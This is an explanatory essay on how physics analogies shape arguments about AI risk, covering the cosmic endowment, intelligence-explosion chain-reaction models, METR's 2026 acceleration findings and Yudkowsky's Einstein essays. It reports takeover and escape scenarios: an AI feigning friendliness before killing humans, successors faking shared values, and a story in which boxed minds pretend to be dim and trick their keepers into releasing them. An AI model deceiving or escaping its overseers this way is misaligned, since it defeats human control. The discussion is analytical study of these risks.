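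As in Bostrom's 2003 argument, a millionfold error does not change the choice between speed and safety. The book also illustrates the total by saying that if the happiness of each life were one teardrop, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. The image helps readers grasp the size of the number but adds no premise about AI.

### Why a paperclip maker would want galaxies

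An argument about goals linked the endowment to dangerous machines. In another 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and people die because they are in the way. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that AIs with many different goals would be driven to acquire resources, because every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and usable energy. This drive became part of the instrumental convergence thesis, though Omohundro thought designers could counteract it if they took special care.

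Tegmark extended the argument to the whole cosmos. He argued that once a civilisation has made the best possible use of its matter, it can do better only by acquiring more. Civilisations that don't try to expand stay small, so those that do will eventually own nearly everything. By his figures, the Earth contains about 10⁵¹ protons and neutrons, and the region reachable at half the speed of light contains about 10⁷⁵. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible could therefore make around 10²⁴ times more by using that whole region than by using the Earth alone.

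That motive applies only to an extremely patient AI whose goal has no upper limit. Suppose an AI cares one per cent less about a paperclip for each year it has to wait. It would value a paperclip made 1,000 years from now at about 0.004 per cent of one made today, and reaching the nearest large galaxy would take at least 2.5 million years. Such an AI would have no use for other galaxies, but it could still want everything on Earth. The danger to people depends on the AI's drive to acquire resources, and that danger would remain even if nobody could ever leave the solar system.

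The size of the endowment also suggests a reason for hope, because a superintelligence could spare Earth and lose only a tiny part of what it could have. Tegmark describes a "zookeeper" AI that keeps some humans as a curiosity, since the zoo would use very little of its resources. In the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recalls a similar fear from when he was a younger adult, that AI would "colonize the universe" and leave humans the solar system as a kind of nature reserve. He now thinks that fear naive.

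Armstrong and Sandberg's plan builds the swarm from Mercury alone, so the Earth would survive intact, though in the dark. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The builders could keep it lit by leaving a gap in the swarm, which would reduce their energy by only that fraction.

Yudkowsky replied to this hope in 2024 by noting that the same fraction of one of the world's largest fortunes would be about $77, and that you can't get $77 from a billionaire just by pointing out how little it is. An AI that places no value on humans has no reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources for them. It might also do its worst damage before it has any galaxies' resources to share. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an AI that boils the oceans to cool its machines, since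 a fast-growing industry confined to one planet has to put its waste heat somewhere.

The cosmic framing made the risk clearer in this exchange. People who imagine a hostile AI tend to ask why a machine would hate us, and the paperclip example shows that it could be dangerous without hating us. Sparing the Earth would take such a small share of the reachable universe's resources that an AI that cared about people even slightly might do it. The question then narrows to whether its makers can give it any such concern at all, and make it last.

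### Page, Musk and the meaning of success

People who agree on all these figures can still want opposite things. Tegmark describes a quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, at a party Musk co-hosted in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior.

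Page had good grounds for his engineering claim, since a 30-gram replicator has no room for a crew. But machines' suitability for space travel does not show that a universe full of them would be good. Tegmark, who called Page's position digital utopianism, doubted that humans could be sure their digital successors shared their values. The machines might only pretend to share them, then pursue other goals once the last humans had died happy.

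Tegmark also noted that a violent takeover by AI and a peaceful succession look remarkably similar on a scale of billions of years. The only difference is whether the last generations of humans are murdered or grow old. That difference matters greatly to those generations, but a framing that measures outcomes in galaxies can make it seem minor.

### Altman's light cone

Musk and Altman were already worried about who would build such a system. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes a 2015 message in which Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Later that year, Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

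In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Altman explained the cap by saying that if OpenAI succeeded, it could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that. The open letter dates the remark to 2020, though it may come from an interview in May 2019.

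The phrase makes sense as physics, because OpenAI cannot affect anything outside its future light cone. But the argument barely depends on the light cone, since the same objection would apply to a company that captured most of the world economy. The cap depended on the expectation that one organisation would win almost everything.

OpenAI later gave up that expectation. According to Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025), the company wrote in May 2025 that its capped-profit structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many strong competitors. (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Money may have been another reason, as *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing the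 cap.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman did not expect anything close to a winner-take-all market. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he was nevertheless worried that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say. These views are consistent, since five companies can compete fiercely and still leave the public out. Anyone who expects a single winner could easily overlook that possibility.

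### Does the light cone have one winner?

Bostrom's book gives this expectation its most careful form. It calls a world with one decision-maker and no opponents a singleton. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's view that human intelligence is already enough for a singleton to take over much of the accessible universe, if it is patient and careful about existential risks. Humanity lacks the necessary unity and patience. In the takeover Bostrom describes, an AI acquires the unity by removing its rivals. It improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset.

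Armstrong and Sandberg described probes that fly directly to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star, so two or three generations of probes could reach every star. With so few generations, the original instructions have little chance to drift. A civilisation that starts early can claim far more than a late one, and it has a motive to do so, because a rival might otherwise take the galaxies and use their resources against it. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that a cautious civilisation might send "police probes" everywhere even if it had no use for the space.

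Physics also makes it hard for a single owner to keep control. Rebels who left in secret at close to the speed of light could get too far ahead for anyone to catch. The expansion of the universe would also eventually stop messages from passing between the owner's colonies in distant galaxies. The owner would then be a large number of isolated copies, with no way to correct a mistake in their original instructions.

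Cosmology doesn't make the outcome all or nothing, because an endowment of 10²⁰ stars is easy to divide. One per cent of it would still hold 10⁵⁶ lives and, on the total view, one per cent of the value. Many people want much less than that. In a 2020 paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, Bostrom recommended satisfying a wide range of values wherever a minute fraction of the total resources would be enough. Someone who expects all or nothing has to believe that one system will get so far ahead of its rivals that it never needs to bargain. That depends on how fast AI improves and how well the rivals keep up.

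### Davis, Torres and Becker

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned an earlier step in the argument, from intelligence to power. In his review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he disputed Bostrom's argument that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans spectacular power over other animals. Davis objected that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no great advantage.

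One participant in the online discussion replied that Stone Age humans spread across the planet as chimpanzees never did, which suggests that something about human minds made them unusually adaptable. Another argued that the rise in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years came from culture, with no matching change in intelligence. The second argument supports Davis's view that intelligence alone gives little power, but it is not very reassuring about AI, which can learn from what humans have already written. The cosmic framing doesn't help resolve this dispute, because an AI has to gain power on Earth before the energy needed to launch probes becomes relevant.

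The philosopher Émile P. Torres opposed the goal of colonising space, arguing in 2018 that it could lead to endless war. Settlers would diverge in body and mind, and the distances would be too great for any government to keep the peace or for rivals to trust one another. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches would reduce part of this problem, because there would be fewer generations in which to diverge. This would work best if one power controlled all the launches, but many people fear that AI will lead to that kind of concentration of power.

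In a 2021 essay, "Against Longtermism", Torres objected on moral grounds that if the loss of astronomical potential is the worst thing that could happen, almost any present suffering looks small beside it, and people might use that potential to justify terrible acts. Longtermists such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill reply that concern for the future has to respect ordinary limits on harming people. That is a reasonable defence of their own position, but those limits come from elsewhere in ethics and do not follow from the figure of 10⁵⁸ lives alone.

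In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, argued that Silicon Valley's plans for space empires and all-powerful AI rest on poor science and give wealthy people an excuse to neglect present problems. The scientific objection is stronger against cities on Mars than against Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal, which uses probes that carry no people. It also does little to weaken the main warning about AI, because an AI would not need space travel to kill everyone on Earth.

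Becker's complaint about neglected problems has more force, because those problems count for little in a calculation that includes 10⁵⁸ future lives. People who worry about AI can avoid this difficulty by leaving the settlement of other galaxies out of their argument. A substantial chance that AI will kill eight billion people this century is reason enough to work on preventing it.

### Sharing with others

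Some later writers still treat the cosmic endowment as the stake but no longer assume that a single winner will take it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends early work on a legal framework for property claims on resources beyond Earth. Such a framework would be useless if one system took everything by force, so the proposal makes sense only if several parties can still bargain.

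*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft by Bostrom (2024), asks whether humanity is entitled to treat the reachable universe as its own. It argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe, the operators of a simulation that humans live in, superintelligences or gods. They might have agreed on norms, much as countries have agreed on the laws of war.

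These beings could matter even if no signal from them ever arrives. Bostrom suggested that distant minds might cooperate without any contact by predicting one another's choices and acting on the predictions. Humans would then have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms. An AI that seized as much of the universe as possible for human purposes might be ignoring the wishes of everyone else who shares it.

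Bostrom later reversed the attitude behind the cosmic endowment. In 2014 he counted every reachable star as a possible home for human-like lives. Ten years later he thought that humans might be permitted to use only some of the resources they could control, and that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong. He left open whether the cosmic host would divide influence by person, by civilisation or by joule of usable energy.

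The proposal is much harder to check than the earlier calculations because nobody knows how to observe a cosmic norm, whereas anyone can dispute Armstrong and Sandberg's dust density and look for a better measurement. Bostrom acknowledged that human moral thinking might seem to be our only source of information about what the host wants. He recommended keeping options open until humans or their successors know more, which is sensible advice for anyone about to build a superintelligence, whether or not there is a host.

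## Chain reactions and singularities: physical models of sudden change

People also borrowed from physics when they argued about whether an AI could suddenly gain power on Earth. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, called the arrival of superhuman machines a singularity, and Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Later writers cited the physicists who calculated in the 1940s that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

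### Singularities and event horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. For example, 1/(10 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 10 and is undefined at 10. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade, and the population on that date was a little over eight billion.

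General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, also has singularities. At the centre of a black hole, the curvature of space and time becomes infinite in its equations, and most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that no signal from inside can cross. According to the theory, the horizon of a black hole with the mass of the sun is about three kilometres from the centre.

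The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1983 Vinge compared the creation of minds greater than our own to the centre of a black hole. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes "a point where our models must be discarded". Introducing a magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the guest editor added a "metaphorical 'event horizon'" beyond which everything becomes unrecognisable.

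These writers kept the idea that prediction fails but dropped the equations physicists use to work out where and why it fails. The comparison to a black hole's event horizon adds very little, because no signal from the future ever reaches anyone. People forecast the future with models, so Vinge's claim depends on whether those models stop working once machines outthink people.

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea of a singularity, many of which were reprinted in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). In his own comment, Hanson explained how a true singularity could arise. An engineer who spent a month becoming 1 per cent smarter would then work 1 per cent faster on the next 1 per cent. If each step were equally hard, the steps would take 1, 1/1.01, 1/1.01² months and so on, which add up to 101 months, so the engineer would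 become infinitely intelligent in a little over eight years. Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made chip designers far more productive for decades, yet chips kept improving at a steady rate because the design problems got harder.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar objection in a comment that Nielsen quoted in *Singularity* (1998). Benford thought that real processes always have a "resistive term", such as friction, which is enough to remove the infinity from an equation. Vinge agreed that nothing had to become infinite and claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". In a post also titled *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found Vinge's claim hard to object to and turned to timing.

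That leaves the modest claim that people will struggle to predict minds much smarter than their own. It doesn't imply that change will be sudden or dangerous. Bostrom, who also took part, wanted to separate three claims: that progress will be very fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can know what follows. If the last were true, nobody would have a reason to steer the outcome, because they couldn't foresee the effects of their actions. Bostrom thought some things were predictable, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere. The word "singularity" suited people who wanted to hurry at least as well as people who were afraid. Yudkowsky, still a teenager, wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity rather than to humanity.

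### The threshold in Fermi's pile

A chain reaction is a more useful model, because it has an equation and a threshold. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite blocks and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, so after n generations the reaction has grown by a factor of kⁿ.

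Fermi raised k to 1.0006. The reaction then doubles after this many generations:

n = ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155

At a factor of 0.9994, only about a tenth of one per cent lower, the reaction halves in about the same number of generations and dies out.

Smaller piles had shown no obvious sign of this. Uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, so stray neutrons are always starting new chains. In a pile with k below 1, the output settles at 1/(1 − k) times this natural supply, which is 100 times when k is 0.99 and 1,000 times when k is 0.999. After each new layer of bricks, the output rises and levels off, until a layer takes k past 1 and the output keeps rising.

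*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a web companion to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts that Fermi announced beforehand which movement of the control rod would make the chain reaction self-sustaining. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down.

When the reaction doubled every two minutes, each generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Generations were this long because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come from the debris of earlier fissions, seconds or even a minute later. If the neutron multiplication factor, k, goes more than 0.65 per cent above 1, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, and a generation takes roughly a thousandth of a second. At a k of 1.02, the output would double about every twentieth of a second, too fast for anyone to push a control rod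 back in.

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared a self-improving AI to Fermi's nuclear pile, arguing that the AI's abilities might shoot up once it passed a threshold like the one for a self-sustaining chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process fades away, but if it leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing. Years of slow progress would then be no evidence that progress will stay slow. Good's "intelligence explosion" had borrowed only a word from physics, while Yudkowsky used the comparison to support a conclusion that people can dispute.

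Yudkowsky's 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" framed the question in economic terms, as one about the returns a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Human evolution was part of his evidence. Natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for millions of years, which suggested to Yudkowsky that the returns had not fallen steeply.

### What AI research would have to be like

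The pile's mathematics applies only if the multiplication factor k stays nearly constant while the reaction runs. Fermi's experiment used up very little uranium, so the last fission was as easy to cause as the first. Research uses up its easiest ideas, so later discoveries are harder to make. Discoveries also vary enormously in value, while fissions are much alike.

A simple model of research allows for this. Suppose that AIs do all the work of improving AI, and that every doubling of their ability lets them work twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes 1.5/2, or 0.75, times as long. If the first takes a year, the next takes 0.75 years, the one after that 0.56 years, and so on. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only four years in total, so ability would rise rapidly towards whatever limit physics or the available computers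 impose. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes 1.25 times as long, and progress slows.

The threshold in this model is a doubling of the work. Below its threshold, the chain reaction in Fermi's pile would have died out, but AI research that missed the threshold would continue, with longer and longer gaps between doublings. Missing the threshold therefore wouldn't prevent superintelligence, but it would give people more time to see it coming.

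Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Suppose that computing power for experiments matters as much as thinking, and that the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the speed of thought then speeds up research by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it also takes about 6 per cent longer, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding. The same rate at which ideas get harder can produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much experiments matter.

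### Hanson's objections

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Hanson accepted that growth could speed up dramatically. Farming and industry had each made the human economy grow much faster, and another such change might make it double every few weeks. But he expected the gains to spread across the world, as most earlier gains eventually had.

Hanson thought innovation consists mostly of small improvements by many people, who copy from one another and trade. He used the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better tools. The laboratory invented the mouse but never got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson also thought that intelligence depends on a large stock of knowledge and skills that no single clever design can replace.

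Yudkowsky replied that the economic record comes entirely from people whose tools and knowledge improved while their brains stayed the same. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its own program would use each improvement to make further ones, so past growth rates would be a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about where the chain reaction takes place. A nuclear pile has to reach a certain size before it becomes critical, because too many neutrons escape through the surface of a smaller one. Ideas escape from companies in a similar way. By this analogy, Hanson thought the critical size was close to that of the world economy, while Yudkowsky thought a single project might be enough. The equation for k can't settle the disagreement, because it applies equally well to both cases. The answer matters a good deal for the risk, since a single project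 far ahead of all others could take control in a way that many rivals growing quickly together could not.

### Research sped up by AI, 2025 and 2026

In 2008 nobody could test any of this. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers and found that AI tools made them 19 per cent slower. The situation was very different by November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had given METR access to internal data.

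*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR team worked for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test scores are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

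Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

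Those figures give some support to Hanson. Researchers who work ten times as fast but make only twice as much progress face something like Benford's resistive term. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objected that faster researchers still have to wait for computers and check their results. But resistance slows growth without necessarily stopping it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on whether AI research has passed the threshold.

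The assessment had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's central date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by that date.

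All the members now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only its AIs than only the world's best human researchers. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Not all of these forecasts depend on a chain reaction. One of the simplest assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, and it still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. The threshold matters more for what happens after that. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a "software-only singularity" occurs, meaning that AI research can keep accelerating without more chips.

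AI is now speeding up AI research, as Good and Yudkowsky expected. The public evidence doesn't yet show whether each doubling will take less time than the last. It is also mixed on whether the speedup is concentrated in one company or spread across several. Anthropic is using models it has not released, so some of its gains stay inside the company, as Yudkowsky imagined. But several companies are developing such systems at the same time, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

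### Ruling out a catastrophe by calculation

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists had checked whether the bomb might end the world, which gave people who worried about AI another reason to take an interest in them. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the bomb, asked whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough heat to keep the reaction going. Hans Bethe calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. Enrico Fermi still offered bets on it just before the test in 1945, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts.

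The calculation compares the heat that burning air would gain from fusion with the heat it would lose as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a version in 1946, a year after the test. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

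The physicist Arthur Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Neither number can be derived by comparing heat gained with heat lost, because that comparison gives a margin of safety rather than a probability. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom counted the test as the first man-made existential risk even though ignition was physically impossible, because on his view risk depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

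Particle colliders raised similar fears. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York asked physicists whether its new collider could create a black hole, produce a form of matter that would convert everything it touched, or cause empty space to collapse into a different state. They argued that it was safe mainly because cosmic rays have struck the Moon at high energies for billions of years without destroying it. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that the reviewers had not said how small a risk would be acceptable. A one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths.

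In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom fixed one weakness in this reassurance by using the Earth's late formation as evidence instead of our own survival.

In 2008, before the Large Hadron Collider opened, reviewers at CERN addressed another gap in the safety argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast enough to fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The reviewers looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. These stars have survived for a very long time, so either the black holes don't form or they do no harm on any timescale that matters.

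### When the calculation is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that a calculated risk is reliable only if the calculation is sound. The full probability of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that the risk calculated from an argument is one in a billion, but that one in 1,000 such arguments is seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is also one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Independent arguments help with this problem in a way that more precise arithmetic doesn't, so it was valuable that CERN's reviewers used evidence from stars as well as the theory that small black holes evaporate.

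Physicists have made such mistakes. The blog post *Don't Worry* quotes a magazine article, written after the discovery of fission, which reassured readers that a chain reaction could not blow up the world. In a French experiment, the neutrons were too fast to cause many further fissions, so the reaction dwindled. Within a few years, Fermi had used graphite to slow neutrons down.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the atmosphere calculation with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected a 6-megaton explosion but got 15 megatons, because they had believed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nielsen, the physicist who commented on Vinge in 1998, was glad that the mistake was about lithium and not about the nitrogen in the atmosphere calculation.

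Nielsen drew the lesson that nature may contain other destructive possibilities that nobody suspects, and that a superintelligence could find them much faster than institutions can build defences. That would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its users wanted. Castle Bravo shows that experts can be wrong about a system whose basic laws they know, though it can't show how many such possibilities exist.

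### Why AI has no such equations

Fermi knew what a pile would do because he could study its parts separately. All nuclei of a given uranium isotope behave alike, and physicists could measure in small experiments how often they absorb neutrons and how many they release. Neutrons in a pile hardly affect one another, so measurements at low power also apply at higher power. As the pile grew, the team counted neutrons and plotted a quantity based on the reciprocal of the count. This quantity falls to zero when the chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, so they could extend the line to predict which layer would make the pile critical.

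The atmosphere calculation used conservation of energy, which set a limit even where the reaction rates were uncertain. The collider reviews relied on the fact that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. AI researchers can use neither argument, because no known conservation law limits how much a new idea can improve a program, and there is no record of past superintelligences to examine. They also can't assume that a larger AI will behave like a scaled-up version of a smaller one, because new abilities can change its behavior.

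Measurement is another difficulty. Fermi had to keep k within 0.65 per cent of 1. The estimates of how much faster Anthropic is progressing range from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. That uncertainty may grow, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* attributes Fermi's safety to this kind of understanding rather than to rules and inspections, of which the pile had few. In an imaginary dialogue, one speaker argues that the self-heating bricks must be safe because every such process reaches a limit, and the other replies that the limit may not be low. The reply is a fair answer to anyone who expects diminishing returns to make AI safe, but it doesn't establish that AI research has a threshold. The case for caution here rests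 on ignorance, which is a good reason not to run a dangerous experiment but is no basis for estimating how likely it is to go wrong.

The Guardian reported that Tegmark and three students nevertheless proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which Tegmark put at 90 per cent. Researchers can check the physicists' work on the atmosphere by remeasuring how fast nitrogen nuclei react, but a probability of losing control depends on judgments about what goals a future machine will have and whether its makers can identify them. The Economist reported that professional forecasters were more optimistic than AI experts, but neither group has an equation it can use to correct the other.

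## Einstein and optimisation: a physicist's picture of a superintelligent mind

Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile to model how quickly an AI might improve, and Albert Einstein to illustrate what the improved mind could do. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, four years before astronomers confirmed its prediction about starlight. In essays from 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky treated this as evidence of how little data a good enough reasoner needs, and imagined a superintelligence as a theoretical physicist without human limits.

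### Twenty-seven bits

In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to see whether its gravity bent their light as Einstein predicted. When a journalist asked what he would do if the results went against him, Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defended this reply with arithmetic in *Einstein’s Arrogance* (2007). One bit of evidence can rule out half of the possibilities, so picking one theory out of 100 million takes

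log₂ 100,000,000 ≈ 27 bits

A test that only one wrong theory in a million would pass supplies about 20 bits of evidence. Applied to 100 million theories, it would leave about 100 candidates. Yudkowsky inferred that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out the right equations before he could think of them. It would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had just enough evidence to think of the theory but not enough to trust it, so his confidence was probably justified.

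Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein might have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Suppose that the evidence had narrowed the field to 1,000 theories, and that 1,000 theorists each picked one at random. The chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The winner would still have had only one chance in 1,000 of being right. Anyone who looks only at the winner will overestimate how much the winner knew.

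*Einstein's Speed* (2008) partly answers this by pointing out that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. It also explains that his evidence came from the laws physicists already had, such as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Einstein studied these laws and asked what a law of gravity with the same character would look like. Yudkowsky warned that many others had failed at this kind of armchair reasoning, and that people remember the ones who succeeded.

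Einstein relied on observation more than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein made no mistake that needed further experimental evidence to correct, and that, as far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used Mercury's orbit only at the end. But in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of the theory would turn Mercury's orbit by 18 arcseconds per century, not the roughly 43 that astronomers needed to explain. Einstein later listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning that version, which he had defended for more than two years.

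### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (2008) is mostly a short story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending about one bit per second for a month and a half. People work out that the four million bits are probably a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and physicists use them to infer the laws of that other universe. Its inhabitants turn out to be rather dim and to be running our universe as a simulation. Without raising suspicion, humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to let them onto their internet and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

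The humans in the story stand for an AI in a sealed computer, and the story implies that limiting what such an AI can see would not contain it for long. Yudkowsky also claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

The standard behind this claim is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that contradict new data are discarded. Yudkowsky argued that human scientists come nowhere near this limit.

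Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam hold about 22 million bits, far more than 27. But almost none of these bits have anything to do with which theory of gravity is true. Over a one-metre fall, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by less than a billionth of a metre, while a single pixel might cover a millimetre. Bayes' rule shows what happens to the odds between them:

P(Einstein | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)] × [P(Einstein) / P(Newton)]

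Both theories predict the same frames, so the first bracketed term is 1 and the odds don't change. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, it has about a millionth of the weight, both before and after the apple falls. Yudkowsky himself noted that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a post by a computational physicist, argues that an AI couldn't deduce even Newton's law of gravity that way. Two apples fall side by side, not towards each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. The pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a special balance and shelter from draughts to measure such a force. An AI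 that had seen only the apples could explain their fall just as well by supposing that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship. The post also presents pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study, then reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

One commenter replied that Newton's theory may only seem simpler because of how people learn physics. Einstein's equation is short, and a mind that had already thought of quantum field theory might find it more natural than Newton's. The physicist answered that a constant downward force, F = mg, is simpler than either and fits the frames equally well.

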